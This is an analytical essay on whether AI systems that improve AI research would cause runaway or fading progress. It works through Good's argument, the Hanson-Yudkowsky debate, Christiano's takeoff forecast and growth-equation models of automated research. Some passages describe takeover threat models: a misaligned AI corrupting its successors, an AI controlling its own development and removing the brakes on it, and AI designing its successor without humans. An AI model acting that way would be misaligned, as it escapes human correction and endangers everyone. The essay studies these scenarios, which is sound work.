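# Recursive self-improvement as a threshold, and the argument that its results would be extreme rather than moderate

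## What the argument claims

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems contribute to the research that produces better AI systems. The idea dates back to at least 1959, but it stayed speculative for decades because no machine could do much of the work. By 2026, AI companies were giving most of their programming and some of their experiments to their own models, which renewed interest in an old forecast. According to this forecast, once AI systems contribute enough to AI research, each advance helps produce the next, and this feedback either fades or makes progress accelerate rapidly, so a moderate result is unlikely.

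### Good's "unquestionably"

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, gave the classic statement of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass even the cleverest human in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, though many later quotations omit this condition.

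The first half of this argument is hard to fault, since a machine that beats people at every intellectual task also beats them at machine design. But "better" could mean any amount of improvement, however small. Suppose human ability counts as 100 and people build a machine at 110. That machine builds one at 115, which builds one at 117.5, and each gain is half the one before. Every machine in the series designs a better machine, as Good required, but the series never passes 120.

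An intelligence explosion requires that the gains not shrink from one generation of machines to the next. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers named this missing premise the proportionality thesis. The economist Tom Cunningham includes it in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a survey of the vocabulary since Good. The thesis is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. A machine ten per cent more intelligent than its designers could then design something ten per cent more intelligent than anything they could have designed. If the designers' intelligence is set at 100, the series runs 110, 121, 133 and keeps growing.

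I. J. Good guessed that if anyone could build a machine of ordinary human ability, then at double the cost it could be ultraintelligent. This is a generous guess about returns on investment. He also thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, a prediction Vernor Vinge quotes in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). That did not happen, which is some reason not to rely too heavily on his confidence.

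The passage also gives no timescale, and ten generations of machines might take ten months or ten centuries. It also leaves out everything a designer needs besides intelligence, such as chips to run experiments on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham and eight other economists, treats Good's sentence as an example of assuming that full automation of research is enough for an explosion. In the paper's models, full automation may not be enough, because ideas can become harder to find and a scarce input can hold back everything else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term recursive self-improvement and defends a version of Good's thesis, granted in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that many people had since questioned Good's word "unquestionably".

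### How AI progress is made

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Training repeatedly adjusts those numbers until the model does well on many examples. How capable the model becomes depends on the computing power used in training (usually called "compute"), the data, and the algorithms, meaning the model's design and the methods for training it.

Researchers improve the algorithms largely by trial and error. They try an idea, often on a small model, and keep it if it helps. These experiments take a great deal of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about nine tenths of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and the rest to final training runs.

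The loop has two stages. In the first, researchers use experiments to develop better algorithms. In the second, those algorithms, together with training compute and data, produce a more capable model. The loop closes when that model helps the researchers with the first stage. There is also a slower financial loop, in which a better model brings in more revenue or investment and the company spends the money on chips and data.

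AI systems entered the first stage in small ways years ago. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) mentions work from 2016 that used AI to find better optimisation methods for training neural networks, and work from 2022 that used it to find a more efficient way of multiplying matrices, an operation that training relies on heavily. AI is now used much more broadly. *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides the work into engineering (writing code, running the infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting them, choosing what to try next). It reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase and could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but was still much weaker at choosing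 goals. Anthropic is describing its own product, but the division is useful even to a reader who doubts the numbers, because it shows that AI carries out much of the work while people still make most of the decisions.

### Exponential growth, algorithmic efficiency and elasticity

The runaway growth in the argument is growth whose percentage rate keeps rising, for example from 10 per cent one year to 12 the next and then 15. This is different from exponential growth, which is growth by the same percentage in every period. Something that grows exponentially at 10 per cent a year goes from 100 to 110, then 121, then 133. In ordinary speech "exponential" just means fast, but exponential growth can be slow, as in a savings account that earns one per cent interest.

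Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute it takes to reach a given level of AI capability. If a new method reaches the same level with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The training time needed to match it on the basic task of predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so on this measure efficiency rose 700-fold, an average of about 2.5-fold a year. The measure is narrow because it tracks only the training time needed to match an old model. Cunningham and colleagues note that a fuller account would include what models can do in practice and whether the same methods help equally at every scale.

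Elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by one per cent and the other inputs stay fixed. If a laboratory hires one per cent more researchers and therefore makes discoveries half a per cent faster, the elasticity of discoveries with respect to researchers is 0.5.

With these terms, the argument's threshold can be expressed arithmetically. Suppose algorithmic efficiency is 1 and rising by 0.5 a year, or 50 per cent. It later reaches 2, and the laboratory has added no staff or chips. How much does efficiency now rise each year?

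| Yearly gain when efficiency reaches 2 | Growth rate | Elasticity of the gain to efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 per cent, and falling | below 1 |
| 1.0 | 50 per cent, as before | exactly 1 |
| 1.2 | 60 per cent, and rising | above 1 |

Better algorithms affect the gain in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they produce more capable AI, which helps with the search. The elasticity in the table includes both effects. When it exceeds 1, Cunningham and colleagues call the result self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as researchers or chips.

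### Competing uses of "recursive self-improvement"

People use "recursive self-improvement" for at least three different things. Researchers at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, sorted some recent uses in a note on the economists' paper. Andrej Karpathy, Elon Musk and others apply the term to any feedback in which a model's capabilities help improve models. Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote Anthropic's account, reserve it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without people.

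As a result, some of the disagreement may be only about what the term means. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Anthropic saw signs of AI helping to speed up AI research, "a process known as recursive self-improvement". A month later Anthropic, using the term for full autonomy, wrote "We are not there yet". OpenAI saw "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in current systems, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. These statements could all be true. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 technical papers and found that they too use the same vocabulary for very different ambitions, from systems that revise their own answers to systems that conduct AI research.

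From here on, "recursive self-improvement" has its broad sense: AI systems contributing to the research that produces better AI systems, whether or not humans still take part and whether or not progress speeds up. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses a similarly broad definition, which includes cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. Under such a definition, the claim that recursive self-improvement has begun is not very informative. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a definition this loose, applied to technology in general, would fit almost any technology in history. But it separates two questions that narrower definitions tend to merge, how much of the work AI does and whether progress is accelerating as a result. Clark's forecast in Axios, a better than 60 per cent chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, concerns only the first. It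 could come true while progress slowed down, if each successor was a smaller improvement than the last.

### Three claims

The modern argument differs from Good's in where it puts the turning point. For Good it was a level of intelligence. Now it is the strength of a feedback loop, which a laboratory could in principle push past the threshold with people still at work, or leave below it with everyone replaced. Spelled out, the argument makes three claims:

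1. There is a threshold in how strongly AI feeds back into AI research. Above it, progress accelerates without any growth in outside inputs.
2. On either side of the threshold, progress fades or runs away, and only a narrow range of feedback strengths gives anything between.
3. If progress runs away, the results for the world are extreme rather than moderate.

The claim that AI could reach the threshold and the claim that the results would be extreme can fail separately. The threshold is easy to find in a simple model, as the table shows, but real AI research might never come near it. For example, the difficulty of finding new ideas might grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

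Even if research does cross the threshold, the claim that there is little middle ground between progress that fades and progress that runs away could still be false, because the strength of the feedback may change. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training much more than others. Progress might therefore accelerate for a while as those parts improve, then stall when the remaining parts hold it back.

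The claim about the world differs in that it concerns economies and governments as well as laboratories. It is also old. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good wrote that after the explosion all the problems of science and technology would be handed to the machines, and that the result would be either "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race". But the loop only requires AI to be good at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these narrow capabilities from the broad ones that most of the economy would need, and in their models the narrow kind can accelerate while the broad kind does not. Software and mathematics, where a machine can check its own answers, might then change beyond recognition while messier work changed slowly.

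*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives several reasons to think that fast AI progress is itself dangerous. Safety research and public deliberation might fall behind; a single AI system with bad aims could corrupt all its successors; larger jumps between models would leave society no chance to learn from the harms of moderately powerful ones; and a lead of a few months could become decisive. These reasons do not show that slower progress would have moderate results, so rejecting the first two claims is not enough to justify a moderate forecast for the world.

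### Three senses of "intermediate"

When someone says that an intermediate outcome is unlikely, or likely, they may have any of three things in mind.

- *A steady moderate pace.* AI doubles the speed of AI research and the speed then stays there. Algorithmic efficiency that used to rise two and a half times a year rises about sixfold a year, for a decade, without accelerating further.
- *A halt at a moderate capability level.* Progress stops, however fast it was going, with AI systems well short of the best human minds. One of the futures that Anthropic describes, and thinks unlikely, is of this kind: the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one turns out not to come from more compute and data, and the trend flattens.
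- *A moderate result for the world.* AI systems become far more able than people, and daily life still changes at a pace that societies can absorb. Even with fully automated AI research, Anthropic notes, more intelligence cannot learn what a drug does over decades of use, or hold elections sooner than a constitution allows.

AI capabilities could improve very rapidly for a year and then hit a limit at a moderate level. Even then, the halt would not guarantee that the world stayed stable. Anthropic expects major changes even if models stay at their mid-2026 level, and cites as an early sign the more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities that one of its models found within weeks.

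The claim that progress either fades or runs away directly concerns only the first sense. It rules out a steady pace, or makes one improbable. It doesn't determine how high runaway progress would go before stopping, or where fading progress would level off, which could be at a low level or an already very high one.

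## The case that self-feeding growth fades or runs away

The claim that AI progress is unlikely to be steady comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who defended it in 2008 against the economist Robin Hanson. Their debate ran on the blog Overcoming Bias, according to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, and they debated again live in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. Yudkowsky used "foom" to describe an AI improving itself, within weeks or hours, far beyond everything around it. He expects either foom or almost no improvement because of the narrow-window argument, which holds that a self-feeding process fades or runs away unless its diminishing returns fall within a narrow range.

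### From a fixed optimiser to a loop

Yudkowsky's June 2008 essay *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* starts from the observation that, in all progress so far, the process making the improvements has hardly changed. Natural selection produced cats without being redesigned by them, and people produced science with much the same brains as the first farmers had. Yudkowsky compared this to a search that jumps from island to island, where good islands tend to lie close to better ones. The search can speed up even though the searcher's ability to jump stays the same. Occasionally something did improve the process itself (sex and science are among his examples), and progress then entered a faster epoch. An AI that could rewrite all of its own code would have no part that had to stay fixed.

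Later that year Yudkowsky used bond interest to explain what happens when growth feeds on itself. Someone who owns a bond paying $10 a year and spends the interest has received $30 after three years. Someone who buys more bonds with the interest gets compound growth. Yudkowsky saw two fixed optimisers in history. Evolution improved brains at a constant or gently rising rate. Human brains, which stayed the same, then built up technology at an exponential or slightly faster rate. He argued that if technology now redesigns the minds that produce it, progress should leave this familiar curve and "either flatline or blow up", and that a gradual takeoff would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns.

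He had real examples of growth that flatlines. An optimising compiler rewrites other programs so that they run faster, and it can also be run on itself. It speeds itself up once, by perhaps 50 per cent, and a second pass brings no further gain. EURISKO, an early AI program that revised its own rules of thumb, improved some of them, used the better rules to make a few more improvements, and then stalled. He had no software example of growth that blows up, so he relied on human ancestry. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to reach *Homo erectus*, so returns on better brains did not seem to be shrinking, at least up to the human level.

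The bond example supports the argument less than it seems to, because reinvested interest grows exponentially for decades without anyone tuning it, and exponential growth is exactly the middle case. The growth stays exponential because the thousandth bond pays as much as the first. Bacteria in fresh broth also grow exponentially, since returns stay proportional whenever growth means making more copies of the same thing. The narrow-window argument therefore needs a further premise, that improving a mind is unlike buying another bond. This is plausible, since a better algorithm isn't another copy of the old one and the next one may not be equally easy to find. But the premise is about AI research, so general facts about feedback loops can't establish it without evidence about AI research itself.

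### The 2013 version

Yudkowsky restated the case in 2013 in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, this time comparing the explosion with two other scenarios. In the "intelligence fizzle", each tenfold increase in effort produces the same small gain. Suppose an AI puts 1,000 units of work into improving itself and gets back the logarithm, 3 units. When it puts those 3 units back in, the logarithm of 1,003 is only 3.001, so the series has already converged. In the "intelligence combustion", AI becomes part of a world economy that has grown roughly exponentially for a long time, and growth shifts gradually to a faster exponential rate.

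He still expected a "bottleneck or breakthrough". AI systems making slow but significant progress on themselves would occupy a border between the two, but "this border need not be wide", and any system on it would be moving steadily towards the explosive side. This last claim is new, and stronger than anything the 2008 version needed.

The simplest illustration uses computer chips that double in speed every 18 months while human engineers design them. If the engineers are instead programs running on the chips, they speed up with each doubling. The first doubling takes 18 months, the next 9, the next four and a half, and so on, so the speed becomes infinite at 36 months. Yudkowsky called this naive and did not believe the numbers, but he took it as a hint that research should go much faster once researchers can use their results to speed themselves up.

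One objection is that chips might get harder to design as quickly as their designers improve. Yudkowsky answered that if difficulty rose that steeply, human engineers, thinking at a constant speed, would have achieved much less than exponential improvement. This answer assumes a constant number of engineers, but he notes himself that Intel invested exponentially more researcher-hours and money in each generation of processors. He adds that computing power grew faster than the investment did, so the returns may still have been high, though the exponential improvement alone isn't enough to show that.

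Returns vary across Yudkowsky's other examples. Exponentially more computing power gives an unchanged chess program only steady gains in playing strength. Better programs did far more. By his figures, Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov, had a chess rating of about 2,700 and used 11.8 billion operations a second, while Deep Rybka 3 later reached 3,202 with 2.4 billion. The number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, yet he very much doubted that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He concluded that no single law of returns covers all these cases. That seems right, and it makes it harder to predict which law AI research would follow.

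### An unpredictable path and an improbable middle

Yudkowsky conceded in 2008 that nobody could calculate the course of a takeoff, because there would be sudden insights, bottlenecks and windfalls of computing power, and the self-improvement loop would magnify every irregularity. A reader asked whether, if the path is that unpredictable, one should simply say "I don't know what will happen", and on what grounds anyone could call a moderate outcome unlikely.

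Yudkowsky replied that these are different problems. Someone who can't predict exactly where the asteroid Apophis will go may still be able to estimate the size of the "keyhole", the small region of space it must pass through to hit the Earth. He thought self-improvement on a human timescale was a similarly small target. Most possible speeds are either so slow that people would call the AI stuck or so fast that they would call it a foom, just as most of the universe is far colder or far hotter than the Earth.

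The distinction is sound, because someone who doesn't know a path can still be confident that it will miss a small target. But the probability of a hit depends on the width of the target and the spread of the possible paths. Astronomers can estimate both, while Yudkowsky gave no figure for either. His reader also noticed that an AI does not begin at a random point on the scale of possible speeds. People do all the work at first, perhaps for many years, and afterwards the AI still depends on them for parts. Progress therefore starts at a human pace, and its speed over the first year or decade depends on how quickly it moves away from that pace.

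Another exchange concerned negative feedback, a force that pushes back harder the faster progress goes. Such a force could keep growth between fading and running away without any coincidence, as a thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees. Yudkowsky asked for an example other than diminishing returns, and asked why the AI wouldn't remove it. He accepted that bureaucracy, which he thought expands when times are good, acts as such a brake on human economies, but he blamed this on stupidity and conflicting incentives that a single AI would not share. He assumed a single AI already in charge of its own development. While companies and governments still control the chips and the budgets, conflicting incentives remain.

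### Hanson: many loops, ordinary growth

Hanson had read the same arguments and was not persuaded. In his December 2008 post *What Core Argument?*, he estimated that an AI would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or about sixty doublings, to go from unimportant to capable of taking over the world. To him, Yudkowsky seemed to expect this within about a week. Yudkowsky replied that the whole process would take longer. He imagined some years of pushing the AI up to a critical point, then a gain of two to six orders of magnitude before it could build molecular machinery, and more after that. The next day he added that his argument would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years.

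Hanson objected mainly to the mathematics. In a real economy dozens of factors grow together, and many of them speed each other up, yet "usually it all adds up to exponential growth", with rare jumps to a faster rate. Picking two factors that help each other and leaving out everything else can produce an equation that goes to infinity. A real foom requires a feedback loop much stronger than all the effects that damp it.

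They also disagreed about how much one can infer from visible room for improvement. Yudkowsky pointed to the many visible flaws in human thinking and guessed that correcting them would speed up the cognitive part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson replied that someone can tell a car's bumper is too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. I think most engineers would side with Hanson.

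Hanson had already tested the theory against history in June. If access to the deepest level of a process matters most, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth far more than anything since, with writing and science next. Hanson counted three strong transitions, to humans, to farming and to industry, and judged the increases in growth rate to be of similar size. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did not help anyone farm. He guessed that the key to industry was networks of specialists, which needed an economy of a certain size and density. Yudkowsky felt that Hanson had overinterpreted him and said it hadn't occurred to him to count farming as a major innovation. The exchange settles little about AI, but Hanson drew the useful lesson that the ability to change one's own workings need not bring the wisdom to change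 them well.

According to Yudkowsky, Hanson expected machine intelligence to move the world economy to a new exponential growth rate, with a doubling time between a month and a year. Even at the slow end of that range, the economy would be about a thousand times larger after a decade. This growth would be steady in the sense that matters to the narrow-window argument, but its results would not be moderate.

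The forecast extends a series of past growth rates, and *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* questions what justifies that inference. To judge whether a 100-megaton bomb on New York would cause human extinction, one would work from the energy released and the economic effect of losing the region. A known mechanism is a better guide than a trend, but in 2008 neither side knew the mechanism for self-improving AI.

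### Christiano: fast, but without a jump

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, later made a different case for gradual change. World output now doubles about every 25 years. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano expects a four-year period in which output doubles before any one-year period in which it does. He reasons partly from common sense that if someone can build an impressive machine this year, someone could probably have built a slightly less impressive but already useful one last year. Past technologies mostly had precursors of this kind, and British output rose through the Industrial Revolution without a visible break.

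Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. So Christiano is predicting acceleration, and he and Yudkowsky disagree about whether there will be a period of it that people can see and react to. Yudkowsky has said that he expects growth to stay near 5 per cent a year until a superintelligent AI kills everyone. The narrow-window argument doesn't settle this disagreement, because it is about whether progress speeds up or slows down, and progress can speed up enormously without skipping any stage.

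### The growth equation

A short equation shows how wide the window is. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, set at 1 at the start, and let dA/dt be the speed at which it rises. The growth equation is

dA/dt = kA^m

where k sets the starting pace and m, the feedback exponent, is the elasticity of the yearly gain to the efficiency already reached. The equation assumes that outside inputs such as staff and chips stay constant, and that m does too.

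To solve it, divide both sides by A^m and add up the changes from time 0 to time t. For any m other than 1, this gives

A = (1 + (1 − m)kt)^(1/(1 − m))

When m is below 1, the bracket grows steadily and A rises for ever, but by a smaller percentage each year. At m = 0.5, for example, A grows like the square of time. When m is exactly 1, the solution is A = e^(kt), ordinary exponential growth. When m is above 1, the bracket shrinks, and it reaches zero at t = 1/((m − 1)k). On that date A is infinite. This is singular growth, and in reality some limit has to intervene first. (Progress can also accelerate for ever without reaching infinity on any date, though not in this equation with a constant m.)

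When m is below 1, growth can stop entirely or just slow down. Yudkowsky's compiler stops improving entirely. But with m = 0.9 and a starting pace of one doubling a year, efficiency still improves a millionfold in 43 years, compared with 20 years at m = 1.

Each doubling of A multiplies the time needed for the next one by 2^(1 − m). The table shows this effect over ten doublings, with k = ln 2 (about 0.69) per year so that every row starts at a rate of one doubling a year.

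| Feedback exponent m | Doubling time after ten doublings | Years taken by the ten doublings | A after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 times the original | 89 | 20 |
| 0.9 | twice the original | 14.4 | 194 |
| 1 | unchanged | 10 | 1,024 |
| 1.1 | half the original | 7.2 | about 135,000 |
| 2 | 1/1,024 of the original | 1.4 | infinite before year two |

The folded-in chip example is the bottom row, since its doubling time halves with every doubling. In the rows for 0.9 and 1.1, by contrast, the pace changes by a factor of two over a thousandfold improvement, which most people would call fairly steady. A thousandfold improvement is ten doublings, which is a realistic distance to consider because the 700-fold gain since GPT-2 is about nine and a half.

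The width of the window therefore depends on how far progress has to go. If "steady" means that the pace changes by no more than a factor of two, m must lie within 1/n of 1, where n is the number of doublings. For three doublings, that allows anything from 0.67 to 1.33. For twenty it allows 0.95 to 1.05, and for a hundred only 0.99 to 1.01. The claim that growth fades or runs away unless m is exactly 1 is strictly true only if progress never ends. Yudkowsky believed that the physical limits were very far away, which would make the window very narrow. But his reader had asked about the first year or decade, and over that period the window may be quite wide.

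Small differences in pace still add up to large differences in capability. After ten years, a process with m = 0.9 has produced a 194-fold improvement and one with m = 1.1 a 135,000-fold improvement, although neither looked dramatic in its early years. Someone who cares about the level of capability on a given date therefore has more reason to accept the narrow-window argument than someone who cares about the pace of improvement.

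In this equation, a system with m slightly above 1 drifts towards explosive growth, as Yudkowsky said in 2013, but if m is slightly below 1, percentage growth falls every year. His claim that every system on the border between bottleneck and breakthrough moves towards explosion therefore depends on the extra assumption that m rises as AI improves. That could happen, for instance while AI takes over a growing share of research.

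The same equation can be used to check Christiano's forecast. If world output follows it with m = 2, starting from a doubling time of 25 years, the next doublings take 12.5 years, then 6.3, 3.1, 1.6 and 0.8. A doubling within four years comes before a doubling within one year, as Christiano forecasts, and the same holds for every m up to 3. A smooth curve can therefore fit his forecast and still go to infinity. His forecast would fail only if the feedback were extremely strong or the curve broke, and Yudkowsky expects a break.

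### When a forecast has two humps

None of this shows how probable the middle is. To estimate that, a forecaster has to state how uncertain they are about m. The following example illustrates the arithmetic with round numbers chosen for convenience. Nobody has measured these inputs.

As before, A = 1 at the start and k = ln 2 a year. This example also assumes a ceiling of a million, where some limit of the methods or machines stops efficiency from rising further. The forecaster's uncertainty about m follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, centred on 1. The standard deviation measures the curve's width, with about two thirds of the probability lying within one standard deviation of the centre. After ten years, the chances are as follows.

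| A after ten years | Standard deviation 0.3 | Standard deviation 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 100 | 29% | under 1% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 21% | 49% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 9% | 41% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 4% | 7% |
| 100,000 to a million | 2% | 2% |
| At the ceiling | 35% | 1% |

Both forecasters use the same equation and the same best guess for m, but the wide forecast has two peaks and the narrow forecast has one. In the wide forecast, about 59 per cent of the probability lies below ten thousand, 35 per cent at the ceiling and only 6 per cent between. The narrow forecast peaks around a thousand, with 90 per cent of the probability below ten thousand and almost none at the ceiling.

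Growth finishes between ten thousand and a million only if m is between about 1.065 and 1.115. That range is narrow compared with a standard deviation of 0.3, so most of the wide forecast for m falls below or above it. In about nine tenths of the cases that end at the ceiling, the equation alone would already have gone to infinity, and the ceiling places all of them at a single value. The two humps therefore come from the wide uncertainty about m together with the ceiling.

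This is the comparison missing from the reply about Apophis. Yudkowsky could reasonably call the middle improbable if he was very unsure about m, as everybody was in 2008. But that improbability reflects the forecaster's uncertainty about how much feedback AI research has, and better measurements could remove either hump or put the most likely value between them. The forecast also depends on the best guess for m. With the wide spread, centring m on 0.7 instead of 1 cuts the chance of reaching the ceiling from 35 per cent to about 8 per cent, and centring it on 1.3 raises it to about 73 per cent.

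The position of the upper hump also depends on the ceiling. If the ceiling were a thousand, both forecasters would give about even odds of reaching it within ten years, so the upper hump could represent growth that stops at a moderate level of capability.

### Population and output over the long run

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), Michael Kremer described a loop of this kind that ran for thousands of years. More people have more ideas, those ideas improve technology, and better technology feeds more people. Kremer found that for most of history the growth rate of world population rose roughly in proportion to population itself. In the growth equation, that is m = 2, the same value as for the folded-in chips.

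He also had something close to a natural experiment. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island from Eurasia and Africa. When Europeans began to reconnect them after 1500, the larger landmasses broadly had the more advanced technology. Eurasia and Africa, the largest, were the most advanced. The Tasmanians had some of the simplest known tools, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. Geography and the supply of domesticable animals also differed, so this evidence for the loop is only suggestive.

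In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a model with random shocks to estimates of world output over some twelve thousand years. His fitted curve typically reached infinity around the middle of the twenty-first century. Roodman didn't take this literally, since growth would have to depart from the curve before then, but the result suggests that the idea of an accelerating loop can come from economic history as well as from AI forecasting.

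Population estimates for periods as early as 5000 BC rest on guesses about how many people the land could support, and early figures for output are largely those guesses multiplied by an assumed income near subsistence. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in 2020 that such numbers are too poor to distinguish steady acceleration over millennia from long periods of slow growth followed by one great change around the Industrial Revolution. If he is right, the record fits Hanson's series of exponential stages nearly as well as it fits Kremer's curve. The acceleration of the last few centuries is much better documented, but it spans far less time.

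The acceleration then ended around the 1960s, when world population growth peaked at about 2 per cent a year and world output was also growing at its fastest. Population growth has since fallen by more than half. The loop lost a link because richer families had fewer children, so extra output no longer led to extra people. The narrow-window argument implies that growth should fade once a process leaves the explosive side, yet world output has kept growing at roughly 3 per cent a year for half a century.

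Growth in rich countries is even harder to reconcile with this argument. Output per person in the United States has grown at about 2 per cent a year since the late nineteenth century, through electrification, two world wars and the arrival of computers, and has doubled a little over four times. If the growth rate at the end was within a quarter of the rate at the beginning, m in the equation must be within about 0.08 of 1. That is possible, but it would be a suspicious coincidence of the kind Yudkowsky told people not to expect.

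In 1995, Charles Jones offered an explanation that doesn't depend on coincidence. The number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States had grown about fivefold since 1950, but productivity growth had not risen. Jones concluded that ideas were getting harder to find and that a growing research workforce was making up for it. Technological growth slows when ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and speeds up again when the workforce grows faster. As long as the workforce keeps growing at a steady percentage rate, any m below 1 therefore gives steady exponential growth in the long run.

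Jones's account also gives a reason for Hanson's observation that many loops usually add up to exponential growth, and it weakens the inference from the history of computer chips, because engineering effort was growing all along. While companies keep increasing their chips and spending at a steady percentage rate, AI progress can stay moderate without diminishing returns following one exact law, even if the loop would fade on its own. But once AI systems do the research, the size of the research workforce depends on AI progress. The growing input that kept the old process steady is then part of the loop, so a century of 2 per cent growth is no evidence that m will stay below 1.

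## What sets the strength of the feedback

The growth equation describes how growth depends on the feedback exponent m, but not what determines m for AI research. Economists derive m from the facts that researchers duplicate each other's work and that ideas get harder to find. They start from the equation Charles Jones used in 1995 to explain why American growth stayed steady while the number of researchers rose.

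### Jones's research equation

Jones's equation gives the speed at which technology improves:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Jones used A for the technology of a whole economy, but in models of AI research A stands for algorithmic efficiency. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that sets how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the pace of discovery. In practice λ is lower, because some researchers try the same ideas and people in a larger laboratory spend more of their time on coordination. With λ at 0.6, doubling the staff raises the pace by about half, and ten times the staff raises it fourfold.

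The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as efficiency rises. If β were 0, a constant workforce could keep efficiency growing by the same percentage forever. With β at 0.5, the same workforce's percentage growth falls by about 29 per cent each time efficiency doubles, because the easier improvements have already been made.

With a constant number of human researchers, this is the growth equation with m = 1 − β. As long as ideas get harder to find, m is below 1, and growth fades unless the workforce expands. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that put this exponent well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

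### When AI does the research

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the resulting loop in two parts: better AI enlarges the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* puts this into Jones's equation by writing research labour as

L = C × A

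where C is the computing power available for research. If a new method halves the compute needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run two. Substituting this for L gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With a fixed stock of chips, δC^λ is constant and serves as k in the growth equation. The exponent is m = 1 + λ − β. Automation adds the λ, because efficiency now also determines the size of the workforce. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, meaning the extra researchers speed up discovery more than the rising difficulty slows it down.

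The table compares two cases with λ = 0.6. Nobody has measured these values for AI research, and I chose them only because they fall on either side of the threshold.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| m with a constant human workforce | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| m with AI researchers on fixed chips | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Each doubling of efficiency, compared with the last | 7% quicker | 15% slower |
| Years for ten doublings, starting at a rate of one a year | 7.2 | 21.6 |

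Before automation, progress slows in both cases, and an observer might describe both as research with strong diminishing returns. After automation, it accelerates in only one. Diminishing returns alone therefore don't rule out acceleration, and the forecast depends on how strong they are.

### Returns to research

The condition λ > β is the same as λ/β > 1. This ratio is the returns to research, r, and it equals the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, provided that effort has been growing at a steady rate. (*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the letter r for the exponent m, so a published "r" can mean either.)

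The ratio is useful because it is easier to measure than λ and β separately. When the workforce grows at a steady percentage rate, the growth rate of efficiency settles at the level where the extra researchers just make up for ideas getting harder to find. The growth rate of efficiency divided by that of the workforce is then λ/β. If research effort doubled every year and efficiency doubled 1.2 times a year, r would be 1.2. Human research can therefore provide evidence about what AI researchers would achieve, as long as ideas get harder to find at the same rate for AI as for people. That is a large assumption, because AI may find some difficult problems much easier than people do, and others much harder.

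*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, illustrates r with a toy model. A fixed set of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency has doubled and the chips can run two researchers. Suppose each further doubling needs three times as many papers as the last: 6, then 18. The doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If each doubling instead needs one and a half times as many papers as the last, they take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over one month, and in the model efficiency reaches infinity after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both versions. The threshold is where the number of papers needed doubles each time, matching the growth in the workforce.

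Although r and m pass 1 together, they can otherwise differ. In Jones's equation, m − 1 = β(r − 1), so if r is 1.2, m is 1.1 when β is 0.5 but only 1.02 when β is 0.1. An estimate of r is therefore enough to tell whether research would accelerate, but working out how sharply also requires an estimate of β.

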